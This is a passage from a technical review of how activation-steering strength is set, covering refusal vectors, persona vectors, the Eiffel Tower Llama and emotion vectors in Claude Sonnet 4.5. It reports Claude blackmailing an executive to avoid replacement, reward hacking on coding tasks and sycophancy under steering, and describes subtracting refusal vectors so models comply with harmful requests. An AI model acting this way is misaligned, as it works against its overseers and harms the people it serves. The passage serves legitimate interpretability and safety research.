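In the same study, the researchers accidentally tested one random vector in Qwen at a length of 2,000, a default setting from the Gemma experiments that they had not adjusted for the new model. Qwen gave repetitive non-answers to all 16 factual questions, although random vectors of that length had barely changed Gemma's choices.

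Researchers also cannot guess the right scale from the model's family. The Gemma model has the larger mean norm here, but in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, which used other models and layers, the Qwen model did, even on its completion tokens.

### Longer vectors look more efficient

Raw vectors cause a different problem when researchers compare several for the same behavior. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, built refusal vectors from seven safety datasets and tested them at layer 16 of two models with the same base, Tülu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They rescaled each vector to length one, subtracted it with increasing strength until the model complied with a harmful request, and recorded the lowest strength that worked.

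They then converted these strengths into multiples of the raw vectors. The table shows the median for Tülu on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The last column is the share of prompts that the vector could flip at any strength, averaged over two tasks: making the model comply with harmful requests, and making it refuse harmless ones.

| Dataset | Raw length | Length added | Multiplier on raw vector | Share of prompts flipped |
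|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer | 2.83 | 6.8 | 2.40 | 0.73 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.40 | 8.2 | 2.40 | 0.93 |
| WildGuardMix | 4.79 | 6.8 | 1.42 | 0.99 |
| HH-RLHF | 5.12 | 6.8 | 1.33 | 0.98 |
| CoCoNot | 5.26 | 6.8 | 1.29 | 0.92 |
| WildJailbreak | 5.90 | 6.8 | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| CoCoNot, examples left out of Tülu's training | 5.92 | 8.2 | 1.38 | 0.93 |

The vectors from Do-Not-Answer and WildJailbreak flipped the median prompt at the same added length. WildJailbreak's vector looks about twice as efficient when the added length is measured in multiples of the raw vector, but only because the raw vector is about twice as long. Bodin and colleagues conclude that comparing vectors without rescaling would favor longer ones for a reason unrelated to their direction.

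The same numbers suggest that a vector's raw length is not its natural unit of strength. If it were, each vector would need about the same multiplier, and the length added would vary. In Tülu, the largest multiplier was 2.1 times the smallest, while the lengths added differed by a factor of only 1.2. In Llama, the factors were 2.3 and 1.2. The researchers tried strengths in fairly coarse steps, which could hide small differences in the length needed, but probably not a twofold one.

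Raw length may still carry some information about a vector's quality. The shortest vector flipped the fewest prompts in both models, even though all the vectors had the same length when tested. A short vector could mean that the dataset's two groups of examples don't separate refusal from compliance well. Otherwise, the relationship is weak. In Llama, the best vector was the third shortest of the seven. A researcher could reasonably treat an unusually short vector as a warning sign, but length is a poor basis for ranking the others.

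### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) used fixed multipliers to steer character traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. An automated pipeline generates prompts that elicit a trait and prompts that suppress it, then subtracts the average activation of the suppressed responses from that of the elicited ones. Researchers can add the resulting vector while the model generates text, or during further training so that the training instills less of the trait in the model itself.

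The coefficients are small. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) used the original pipeline unchanged and tried coefficients from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25 on two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This range makes sense only if the vectors keep their raw length. Ordinary tokens in the Qwen models discussed earlier had mean norms of roughly 240 to 840, so a unit vector multiplied by 3 would have a relative strength of at most about 0.01.

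Raw vectors made it easy to extend the experiment to a new model. For the larger Qwen model, the researchers kept the same coefficient range and steered at about the same relative depth, moving from layers 20 and 16 of 28 to layers 34 and 27 of 48. With unit vectors, they would probably have needed a different range for the Llama model, as Kelkar and colleagues did when moving from Gemma to Qwen. Even with raw vectors, though, the same coefficient can produce different relative strengths. In the Qwen3 models mentioned earlier, raw vectors measured 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation norm, so a coefficient of 3 would give relative strengths from 0.36 to 0.81.

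The effect of a coefficient also depends on whether researchers apply the vector during or after training. Anthropic's researchers found that subtracting a persona vector after training could reduce general ability, while adding one during training did little harm. In one informal test, they added the "evil" vector with a coefficient of 3 while training a model on correct medical advice. The model scored 72.3 on MMLU, compared with 72.4 before training. Training can adjust the weights to compensate for the added vector, so this result doesn't show that a coefficient of 3 would be harmless in a finished model.

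### Are fixed multipliers good enough?

Fixed multipliers are simple to use, since the formula has one number and nobody has to measure an activation norm, but skipping that measurement saves very little work. Building the vector already requires running hundreds of examples through the model, which took Panickssery and colleagues less than five minutes per vector, and the same activations can be used to estimate the norm. Finding a good coefficient takes more work. Kelkar and colleagues tried eight nonzero values for every vector, in ranges they had first found by hand. They would still have needed to tune the coefficient if they had measured the norms, but the measurements could have given them a starting point.

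A better argument is that the raw length reflects the natural difference between two behaviors. A multiplier of 1 adds that difference, which is easier to interpret than a coefficient of 2,000. It is also a decent first guess. In *Genesis Steering*, across the vectors from seven datasets and both models, the median harmful request flipped at 1.1 to 2.5 times the vector's raw length. The range of 0 to 3 for persona vectors is similar.

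But the raw length depends on the examples as well as the behavior. All seven datasets concern refusal, yet their vectors differ in length by a factor of two within a single model. Activation Addition, which builds each vector from a single pair of examples, needed coefficients as high as 15, although it also steered fewer tokens. The raw length is a useful starting point for vectors averaged over many examples, but a poor basis for comparing two vectors. Researchers who rescale their vectors can't use this argument unless they report the original lengths.

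A fixed multiplier is mostly sufficient for one layer of one model, because a multiplier and a fraction of the layer's mean norm are interchangeable there. Someone who wants to steer one model toward one behavior can just tune the multiplier.

However, a coefficient that works for one set of weights may not work for another checkpoint of the same model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) steered checkpoints from different stages of training. For the open model Apertus, a coefficient of 0.5 on the "evil" vector worked in later checkpoints but made the earliest ones incoherent. The paper used 0.2 for checkpoints trained on up to 4.2 trillion tokens and 0.5 after that, then joined the two sets of results. A change in the trait at that point could therefore come partly from the stronger steering. The instruction-tuned versions also needed new coefficients.

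Even with the weights fixed, the right strength varies between prompts. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticizes contrastive activation addition because the multiplier ignores how much of the behavior is already present. The Llama 2 results fit this criticism. In the 13B model, a multiplier of 1 raised the corrigibility score by 0.26 with no system prompt, 0.14 with a system prompt asking for corrigibility, and 0.06 with one asking for the opposite. A ceiling effect could explain the smaller gain with the supportive prompt, where the score reached 0.93, but not the smallest gain, which started from 0.53. The amount of corrigibility already present therefore doesn't fully explain the difference.

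Bodin and colleagues found a larger difference in the strength needed to make Tülu refuse harmless requests. With a vector built from all their datasets, the median strength was 1 on their scale for requests from OR-Bench, which resemble harmful ones, and 5 for ordinary requests, such as one to write a recipe. The model was probably already close to refusing the OR-Bench requests. Expressing the strength as a fraction of the layer's mean norm would leave this fivefold difference unchanged.

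## Finding a coefficient from the layer's norm: the Eiffel Tower Llama

Measuring a layer's norm can narrow the search for a coefficient before any tuning begins. Louapre did this in November 2025 while trying to reproduce an Anthropic steering demonstration with an openly available model. For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it would write about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge. Anthropic's researchers produced this behavior by increasing the activation of a single sparse autoencoder feature, without a special prompt or retraining.

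### Multiples of a feature's maximum activation

A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes a number for each feature, called its activation, from the residual stream h. On any one token, almost all activations are zero. The decoder has a direction d for each feature and approximately rebuilds h by adding up these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

Researchers can steer with a feature by adding a multiple of d to every token, as with any other steering vector. They can also clamp the feature, which means holding its activation at a chosen value t. If the encoder reads an activation of z, clamping turns h into

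h + (t − z)·d

When the feature is inactive on a token, z is 0, so clamping it to t is the same as adding t·d. The two methods differ only where the feature is already active. Clamping resembles setting a target projection, except that z comes from the encoder and usually differs from the dot product h·d.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the research behind the demonstration, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured t in multiples of the feature's maximum activation, the highest value it reached on the autoencoder's training text. When they clamped the bridge feature to 10 times its maximum at every token, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping a transit infrastructure feature to 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have. They usually tried multiples between −10 and 10, and multiples around 100 typically made the model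 repeat itself endlessly.

This unit seems to work fairly well across features within one model, at least for predicting damage. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. For all 29, MMLU accuracy held up at values between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The researchers tried only nine values between −20 and 20, so they could have missed moderate differences between features.

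The intended effects varied much more. Moving an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the same move on an immigration feature changed it by only 3.9%.

Louapre found that Anthropic's range of 5 to 10 times a feature's maximum activation didn't work for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A published sparse autoencoder for layer 15 of the model's 32 layers had one clear Eiffel Tower feature, with a maximum activation of 4.77. Anthropic's range would therefore mean coefficients of about 25 to 50, but values above 20 almost always produced gibberish. The average activation norm at that layer is about 15, so the range corresponds to roughly 1.6 to 3.2 times the norm.

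Louapre couldn't explain how Claude had tolerated such high multiples. One possibility is that the multiples were high but the relative strengths weren't. With m for the maximum activation and N for the layer's mean norm, clamping an inactive feature to k times its maximum has a relative strength of

k·m/N

In Llama, m/N is 4.77/15, or 0.32. If the bridge feature's maximum were only 5% of the norm in Claude, 10 times the maximum would be a relative strength of 0.5.

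The ratio may have been lower in Claude for two reasons. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoder with a penalty that makes it underestimate activations, which would lower the recorded maximum. The autoencoder also had 34 million features, so several related ones may have represented the bridge together. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is why a single feature has to go beyond its natural range to have an interesting effect. But Claude 3 Sonnet may simply have been more robust to steering.

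### Bounding the search with the norm

Louapre instead based the search range on the norm of the layer's activations. The decoder direction has length one, so the coefficient equals the length of the vector added. This length should be at most about the norm, so that the added vector doesn't overwhelm the model's own activations. At layer 15, that means a coefficient between 0 and 15.

For each coefficient in a sweep over this range, the steered model answered 50 prompts from Alpaca Eval, a standard set of instructions. A second language model, GPT-OSS, acted as judge. It gave each answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for including the Eiffel Tower, for following the instruction and for fluency. The sweep showed three regimes:

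| Coefficient | Relative strength | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Below 0.33 | Almost the same as the unsteered model |
| 5 to 10 | 0.33 to 0.67 | More references to the Eiffel Tower, but less fluent and less relevant answers |
| Above 10 | Above 0.67 | Gibberish, such as the letter "E" over and over, and fewer references to the tower |

Most of the change happened between 7 and 9. To pick a coefficient, Louapre took the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is zero if any of them is zero. A plain average would have favored no steering, because an unsteered model gets nearly full marks for fluency and instruction following. The best coefficient was 8.5, which is 0.57 of the layer's norm and 1.8 times the feature's maximum activation.

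The norm was a much better guide here than Anthropic's multiples, the lowest of which would have been almost three times too high. But the norm gave only the rough scale, since the transition between 7 and 9 takes up less than a seventh of the range from 0 to 15, and finding it required generating and judging hundreds of answers.

Even the best coefficient worked poorly. On 400 new prompts, it scored 1.03 for including the concept, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. Its harmonic mean, averaged over the answers, was 0.44. An unsteered model with a system prompt telling it to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response scored 1.67, and 1.55 for fluency. An answer with no zeros has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so an average of 0.44 implies that at least 56% of the steered answers got a zero on one or more of the three criteria.

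Much of the lost fluency came from repetition. Louapre reduced it by sampling words less randomly and penalizing words already used, which improved fluency without reducing references to the tower. The highest usable coefficient therefore probably depends partly on how words are sampled, which measuring activations would not reveal.

### The same coefficient on two questions

Before the sweep, Louapre had tried the feature on Neuronpedia, a website where visitors can steer models. The right coefficient depended on the question:

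| Question | Coefficient 8 | Coefficient 11 |
|---|---|---|
| "Who are you?" | The model claims to be a large metal structure | Repetitive gibberish |
| "Give me some ideas for starting a business" | No obvious effect, except perhaps a slight French flavor | A clear mention of the Eiffel Tower |

These are only two examples, and a value between 8 and 11 might have worked for both. But scores in the sweep also varied widely between prompts at every useful coefficient, with some answers succeeding and others failing completely.

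Expressing the two coefficients as fractions of the layer's mean norm wouldn't help, since the added vectors would stay the same. Scaling to each token's own norm probably wouldn't help much either. The coefficient of 11 is 38% larger than the coefficient of 8, and norms at the ends of prompts and in generated text vary much less than that in this model, at least at the deeper layer that Aparin and Gaintseva measured.

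Clamping wouldn't remove the difference either. The Eiffel Tower feature is active on 0.007% of tokens in ordinary text, so it was probably inactive on both questions. Clamping it to a given value would then add a vector of the same length for both questions, at least until the model began writing about the tower.

The difference more likely comes from how the model responds to the same amount of steering. A question about identity leaves room for a strange answer, whereas a request for business ideas makes the model very likely to list businesses, so it may take more steering to make it mention the Eiffel Tower. This would fit the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, in which the best coefficient depends on the context.

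A range based on the norm can therefore rule out coefficients that are too weak or too strong for almost any prompt. Within that range, someone who wants a single coefficient has to choose the best compromise across many prompts.

### Clamping and adding

Louapre also compared adding 8.5 units along the feature's direction with clamping the feature at 8.5. Clamping led to more references to the Eiffel Tower, with no loss of fluency or instruction following.

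Clamping may help by keeping the feature's activation from going too high. When the model writes "Eiffel Tower", the feature's own activation can reach about 4.8. Adding 8.5 brings the total to about 13.3, well into the range where the sweep produced gibberish. Clamping keeps it at 8.5. However, this should mainly have improved fluency, whereas the gain was in references to the tower.

Louapre suggests that clamping counteracts other features that may suppress the Eiffel Tower concept. This is hard to reconcile with the clamping formula. A sparse autoencoder's activations are normally never negative, so clamping to 8.5 can't add more than 8.5 units. It could add more only if the code held the dot product h·d at 8.5, since a dot product can start below zero. The reason for the improvement is still unclear.

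Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, got the opposite result. AxBench is a benchmark that compares steering methods on 500 concepts in two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, and Louapre took the three-part scoring from it. Its steering strength is a factor multiplied by the maximum activation. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 factors, chose the best on five instructions and tested it on five others. The table gives the average harmonic mean, out of 2:

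| Model and layer | Prompting | Adding the feature | Clamping the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.177 | 0.063 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.151 | 0.061 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.191 | 0.126 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.140 | 0.120 |

Adding scored more than twice as high as clamping in the smaller model, but the two scored nearly the same at layer 31 of the larger one. In Wu and colleagues' concept-by-concept comparison at that layer, clamping scored higher about 49% of the time, counting ties as half. Their results therefore disagree with Louapre's mostly in the smaller model and at the earlier layers. Llama 3.1 8B is close in size to the larger Gemma model, so model size could partly explain the disagreement.

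The autoencoders may also have put clamping at a disadvantage in the smaller model. They came from the base version of Gemma-2-2B, but the benchmark steered the instruction-tuned version. Adding uses only the decoder's direction, while clamping also requires an accurate estimate of the current activation from the encoder, so a mismatch between the two versions would probably hurt clamping more.

How Wu and colleagues implemented clamping could also matter. They noticed that, oddly, very small clamping factors affected the model much like very large ones, bringing in the concept at the expense of the instruction. Their printed formula for z omits the threshold that sets weak encoder readings to zero. This may just be shorthand, but if the code also omitted the threshold, it would have subtracted a nonzero reading from nearly every token, so a small factor could have caused a large change.

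Poor feature labels probably explain some of the low scores for both methods. The benchmark's concepts came from automatically generated descriptions, which Wu and colleagues say often focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract meanings. If a label is wrong, no coefficient will make the feature produce the labeled concept. Poor labels don't explain why adding scored higher than clamping, since both methods used the same features and labels.

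Better labels helped clamping a great deal in a later experiment. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labeled features of Gemma-2-9B using people's tags from Stack Exchange posts. They clamped each feature at values from 100 to 575 and chose the best value for each. For several topics, the scores came close to those of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that scored about 0.6 in AxBench, but were still below those of prompting. Clamping can therefore work well in a Gemma model, but they did not test adding, which might have worked even better.

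Jørgensen and Hansen also say they improved on AxBench by choosing a strength for each feature, because they say AxBench used one value for all features. But Wu and colleagues write that they chose a separate factor for every concept. The better labels are therefore a more likely reason for the higher scores, although Jørgensen and Hansen also used more prompts to choose each strength.

### How precise is the half-norm figure?

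Louapre's sweep covered one feature in one model, so a relative strength of about half the norm is only a reasonable first guess for other features. Wu and colleagues found that the best factor varied between concepts even within a layer.

The figure of 8.5 is approximate. For the comparison on 400 prompts, Louapre calculated that a difference between two methods had to be at least 0.14 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The same formula gives 0.39 for the 50 prompts used for each point in the sweep, so coefficients of 8 or 9 could easily be as good as 8.5.

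The judges also made mistakes. Louapre's judge sometimes did not count Paris or a large metal structure as a reference to the Eiffel Tower, and Jørgensen and Hansen found texts that clearly matched the concept but scored zero for it. Such a literal judge could make the best coefficient look higher than it is, because weaker steering is more likely to produce indirect references.

Louapre's average of 0.44 is well above the 0.14 to 0.19 that Wu and colleagues report for adding a feature, but the two experiments used different models, concepts and judges. Prompting also scored higher in Louapre's test (1.67, compared with at most 1.075 in AxBench), so some of the difference probably comes from an easier concept or a more generous judge.

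Louapre also used the norm to set search ranges at other layers. An automated search tuned eight Eiffel Tower features together, in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. Each coefficient could range from zero to the layer's number, which is close to the norm at that layer. The result was only slightly better than steering the single feature at layer 15, perhaps because the features were redundant or because the noisy scores hid the best combination. Since each feature had its own coefficient, the search doesn't show whether 0.57 of the norm would be a good setting at the other layers.

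## Strength as a fraction of the norm: emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later uses

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues built vectors for 171 emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate", and steered the model with some of them. They state every strength as a fraction of the average activation norm at the steered layer, so at 0.5 the added vector is half as long as a typical activation. Claude's weights aren't public, so a raw coefficient would be of little use to outside researchers, but they can at least try the same fraction in their own models.

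To build the vectors, the researchers had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each emotion without naming it. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, since these probably have little to do with emotion.

### Half the norm on a few tokens

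The researchers first tested whether the vectors could change Claude's stated preferences. They wrote 64 activities, from solving mathematical proofs to helping someone defraud elderly people, asked Claude to choose between them in pairs, and used the choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity. They then steered on the tokens that described half of the activities, with a strength of 0.5 at each of several middle layers, left the other half unsteered, and repeated the comparisons.

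Of the 35 vectors tested, the "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity half the time, it would choose it 77% of the time after a 212-point gain and 15% of the time after a 303-point loss.

At this strength, however, steering may have impaired Claude's reading of the activities, which could explain some of the change in Elo scores. The researchers also asked Claude to describe what it is like to help defraud elderly people, while steering toward "blissful" on the words describing the activity. At a strength of 0.1, Claude refused, as it did without steering. At 0.3, it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote about making someone's day brighter and didn't mention fraud. The researchers note that strong steering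 may confuse the model.

A strength of half the norm also pushes activations far outside the vector's normal range. Across the 64 unsteered activities, the readings for "blissful" ran from −0.019, for giving instructions for a mass-casualty attack, to 0.038, for brainstorming wild ideas, a range of 0.057. If these readings are cosines, like several of the study's other measurements, adding half the norm to an activation that starts perpendicular to the vector raises the cosine to 0.45, about eight times that range, whereas a strength of roughly 0.06 would cover it.

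*FearCaut-Qwen* rejects scaling by the norm for a similar reason. In its Qwen model, the difference between emotional and neutral examples was about a seventh of the norm, so a coefficient of 1 would have added a vector about seven times as long as that difference. The paper predicts, probably correctly, that this would produce broken text. But the norm could still serve as the unit, because a coefficient of 0.14 would have added a vector about as long as the difference. It is useful to also report the length of the raw vector, since the norm alone doesn't show how much the model's activations normally differ between two emotions.

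The preference experiment also showed that steering at the same fraction of the norm can have different effects at different layers. The readings for "blissful" and "hostile" predicted Claude's preferences about equally well at different depths, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that attention heads there may use the emotion representations to pick the preferred option. If so, a vector added after those heads would be too late to influence the choice, regardless of its norm.

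### Smaller fractions for whole transcripts

For longer tasks, the researchers used strengths of at most 0.1 in either direction. One test measured how often Claude used blackmail when it played an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers ran this test on an earlier snapshot of the model, because the final version recognized the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

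In another test, they gave Claude coding tasks that it could not complete honestly, and counted how often it cheated by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. This is called reward hacking. The table shows the results for the blackmail scenario and for one of the coding tasks, which asked for an impossibly fast way to add up a list:

| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
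|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate", 0.05 | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm", 0.05 | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate", 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm", 0.05 | 0% | 0% |

Across all seven coding tasks, reward hacking rose from about 5% to 70% as the strength of the "desperate" vector increased from −0.1 to 0.1.

These strengths are much smaller than those in Louapre's experiment, where steering below a third of the norm had almost no effect on the Eiffel Tower Llama. The models, vectors and behaviors all differ, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. One plausible reason is that Claude already blackmailed or cheated in about a quarter of the unsteered runs, so a small change to its activations could be enough to change its decision. An ordinary question, by contrast, gives a model almost no reason to mention the Eiffel Tower.

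The strength that produced the most blackmail also varied between emotions. With the "angry" vector, blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then declined. At 0.1, Claude told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as leverage. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result. Claude's behavior had become more extreme, but someone who looked only at the blackmail rate might conclude that the steering had stopped working.

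In tests, steering toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. In one example, a user claimed to make paintings that predict the future. Claude called this a gift with the "loving" vector at 0.1, but with the "calm" vector at −0.1 it told the user in capital letters to see a psychiatrist at once. Steering at a strength of 0.1 affected Claude's judgment but left both answers readable.

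### Why the number of tokens and layers matters

The preference test used five times the largest strength in the blackmail test, but on far fewer tokens. As with the anger vector in GPT-2 XL, a model can probably tolerate much stronger steering on a few tokens than on all of them. When every token is steered, small changes can build up because each new token attends to many activations that contain the vector, and the model also processes text it generated while steered.

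Xenos and colleagues found evidence of such a buildup in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. They chose the settings based on the first reply and kept them for the rest of the conversation. With ordinary difference-of-means vectors, the share of fluent replies fell from 65% in the first few turns to 13% in the last few, mostly because the model got stuck repeating itself. Without steering, all the replies stayed fluent. Setting the strength as a fraction of each token's own norm did not prevent the decline. The decline was much smaller, from 98% to 83%, with vectors from the researchers' own method, which filters out variation shared with other concepts.

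The number of layers matters for a simpler reason, which is that the added vectors sum. Suppose the code adds a fraction c of the norm along the same direction u at each of L layers in a row. If the norm doesn't grow, the total relative strength is c × L. If the norm grows by a factor g per layer, the earlier additions are diluted, and the total at the last steered layer is

c × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + … + 1/g^(L−1))

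*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered at every layer at once, with strengths from 0.005 to 0.05 of the norm. In SmolLM2-1.7B, one of its models, the additions over 24 layers would total 0.12 to 1.2 times the norm if the norm stayed constant. If the norm grew by 4.5% per layer, as in GPT-2 XL, they would total 0.08 to 0.76 times the final layer's norm. These totals are similar to the strengths used in single-layer experiments, although the strength at each layer is about ten times smaller.

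This complicates comparisons between steering one layer and steering several. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) adds a vector at several layers of a model that handles text, images and audio, and scales it at each layer to the same fraction of the current norm. Its single-layer controls use the same normalization and change only the number and position of the layers. If the fraction also stayed the same, the controls received much less steering in total, which could explain a weaker effect from one layer. A fairer comparison would also steer a single layer at about the combined strength.

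### The same fraction in Qwen and Gemma

A later experiment, in 2026, tested emotion steering in two open models, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B. The researchers built their vectors much as Anthropic had and steered at layer 40, which is 63% of the way through Qwen and 65% through Gemma. They scaled the vector by each model's activation norm at that layer. They tried strengths from −0.5 to 0.5 in Qwen, but kept the main sweep in Gemma between −0.2 and 0.2, the range in which that model stayed stable.

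A vector that combined "happy", "loving" and "proud" made both models more sycophantic, from baselines of about 20% in Qwen and 17% in Gemma. The effect had the same direction in Claude, but the usable strength carried over less well. If the ranges reflect the models' limits, Qwen could be steered two and a half times as strongly as Gemma, relative to each model's norm, at nearly the same relative depth.

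The true ratio could be larger or smaller. Qwen also broke down when the researchers steered it far enough toward negative emotions, so ±0.5 is the range they tested, not a safe limit. Massive activations could also have inflated Gemma's average norm, which would make a nominal strength of 0.2 much stronger for ordinary tokens. Or Gemma may be more sensitive to these vectors.

The narrower range also makes one finding harder to interpret. When the researchers steered away from positive emotions, Qwen became harsher, as Claude had, but Gemma did not. Qwen's harshness rose mainly at strongly negative strengths, which the main Gemma sweep didn't include. Gemma may not have this trade-off, or it may become unstable before the trade-off appears. An experiment that matches only the nominal strength can't distinguish between these possibilities.

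The researchers also found that steering late layers of Qwen had almost no effect. They think this is because a vector added there has too few layers left to influence. Together with the results from Claude, this suggests that researchers have to test which layer to steer, even when they set the strength as a fraction of the norm.

### A formula for every layer

In June 2026, a researcher proposed a formula that would remove the need to tune the coefficient. The code first runs a small set of prompts through the model and records the mean norm N at each layer. It then adds the unit vector u at each steered layer with the coefficient

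a = N/√d

where d is the number of entries in the residual stream vector.

The formula includes N to keep the relative strength equal across layers. It includes √d because the projection of an activation h onto a random direction has a typical size of ‖h‖/√d, though positive and negative values cancel to give an average of zero. The formula therefore adds about as much along u as an activation typically has along a random direction.

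That is a reasonable unit, but the derivation doesn't show that it is the right amount to add. Researchers choose steering directions because activations differ along them, so the directions aren't random. Activations also vary much more in some directions than in others. The √d could still be useful if wider models need smaller fractions, but comparing models of similar width can't establish this. Going from 3,584 to 4,096 dimensions, for example, changes √d by only 7%.

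With 4,096 dimensions, √d is 64, so the relative strength is 1/64, or about 1.6% per layer. That would probably be too weak at a single layer, but the researcher steered all layers between 40% and 90% of the model's depth, which is sixteen layers in a 32-layer model. If the norm doesn't grow and the directions agree, the total is 16/64, or 25% of the norm. If the norm grows by 4.5% per layer, the total is about 18%. If the norm doesn't grow but the directions are perpendicular to one another, the total is about 6%.

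The total also grows with the number of layers, because the formula equalizes only the strength at each layer. In a model with the same width and 48 layers, the same rule steers 24 layers, for a total of 38%.

The researcher tested the formula on four instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, using vectors meant to make them safer. On two sets of harmful requests, Gemma gave safe answers 98.9% of the time without steering, Qwen 89.6%, Llama 88.6% and Mistral 62.7%. All four improved with positive steering and got worse with negative steering. At the strength set by the formula, Gemma reached 100% and Qwen 97.3%. At three times that strength, all four collapsed. The researcher concluded that different architectures reach their limit at the same relative strength because the formula removes the differences in norm.

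The evidence for a common limit is weak. A collapse at three times the formula only shows that each model's limit is somewhere below that. Both models would have collapsed by 3 even if one failed at 1.2 times the formula and the other at 2.9. Even a gap as large as the one between the Qwen and Gemma ranges in the sycophancy experiment would fit between 1 and 3. To locate the limits, the researcher would need much finer steps and a separate measure of fluency. A comparison with fixed multipliers would also help show whether normalization brought the limits closer together.

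Another weakness of the safety scores is that they cover only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Gemma's score could also rise by only 1.1 points. The improvements at the formula's strength may be real, but the models would need to be tested on harmless requests to show whether they remained useful.

Still, the size of the limit is plausible. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, three times the formula gives a total of 75% of the norm, or 55% with 4.5% growth. The Eiffel Tower Llama started producing gibberish at about two-thirds of the norm. The similarity could be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that strengths add up across layers. The researcher also found that steering every token had stronger effects than steering only the last one, but steering only the last token was stable over a wider range. A limit stated as a multiple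 of the formula therefore applies only to one choice of which tokens to steer.

### The layer's mean norm or each token's own norm

The Claude study and the per-layer formula both use an average norm, so every token at a layer receives a steering vector of the same length. Xenos and colleagues instead use the activation norm of the token being steered, and argue that a given fraction of it has the same meaning in every layer and model.

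The two rules differ only for tokens whose norms are far from the average. Suppose ordinary tokens have a mean norm of 20 and the strength is 0.5:

| Token's norm | Length added, using the mean norm | Relative strength for this token | Length added, using its own norm | Relative strength for this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.5 |
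| 2,600 | 10 | 0.004 | 1,300 | 0.5 |

Scaling by the mean norm pushes tokens with small activations the most relative to their size. If each token starts out perpendicular to u, its cosine with u rises to 0.71 for the token with norm 10 but only to 0.24 for the one with norm 40. Scaling by each token's own norm raises the cosine to 0.45 for both.

The last row of the table is an attention sink. Scaling the steering vector by the mean norm leaves this token almost unchanged, while scaling by the token's own norm produces an enormous vector. Xenos and colleagues describe steering tokens only during generation, which should avoid the problem. Anyone who also steers the prompt could skip the sinks or cap the norm used in the formula at a few times the median.

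For generated text in most instruction-tuned models, norms vary so little that the choice hardly matters.

The rules also behave differently when code steers several layers, because each addition makes the activation longer. A mean norm measured beforehand stays the same, but a token's current norm includes the earlier additions, so each new vector is longer than the last. For example, if an activation of length 1 starts perpendicular to u and is steered at ten layers with a strength of 0.2 per layer, the mean-norm rule adds a total length of 2.0 and the current-norm rule adds 3.2, assuming the layers themselves add nothing. At strengths of 0.01 or 0.02 per layer, the difference is negligible.

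Xenos and colleagues didn't compare the token's own norm with the mean norm, so their experiments don't show which works better. They also didn't test whether the same fraction has the same effect everywhere. For each AxBench concept, they tried eleven strengths from 0 to 1 in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and picked the one with the highest score. One value would have been enough if the effect were the same everywhere, but they may have tuned the strength only to give every method its best chance.

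Their results suggest that improving the direction may help more than refining the strength. On AxBench, replacing ordinary difference-of-means vectors with their filtered ones raised Gemma's score from 0.48 to 0.84 out of 2. Both kinds of vectors used the same strength rule and the same eleven values. The relative gains were larger in Llama and Qwen.

### Searching 224 configurations for a storm

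An art project shows that finding the right steering strength can still take a lot of searching after normalization. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) describes an installation in which a language model endlessly continues a Joseph Conrad novella about a ship in a typhoon. To make the text calmer or stormier, the artists steered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the difference between its average activations on calm and stormy passages from the book. One of them had rated all 529 paragraphs on the Beaufort wind scale, from 0 for calm to 12 for a hurricane.

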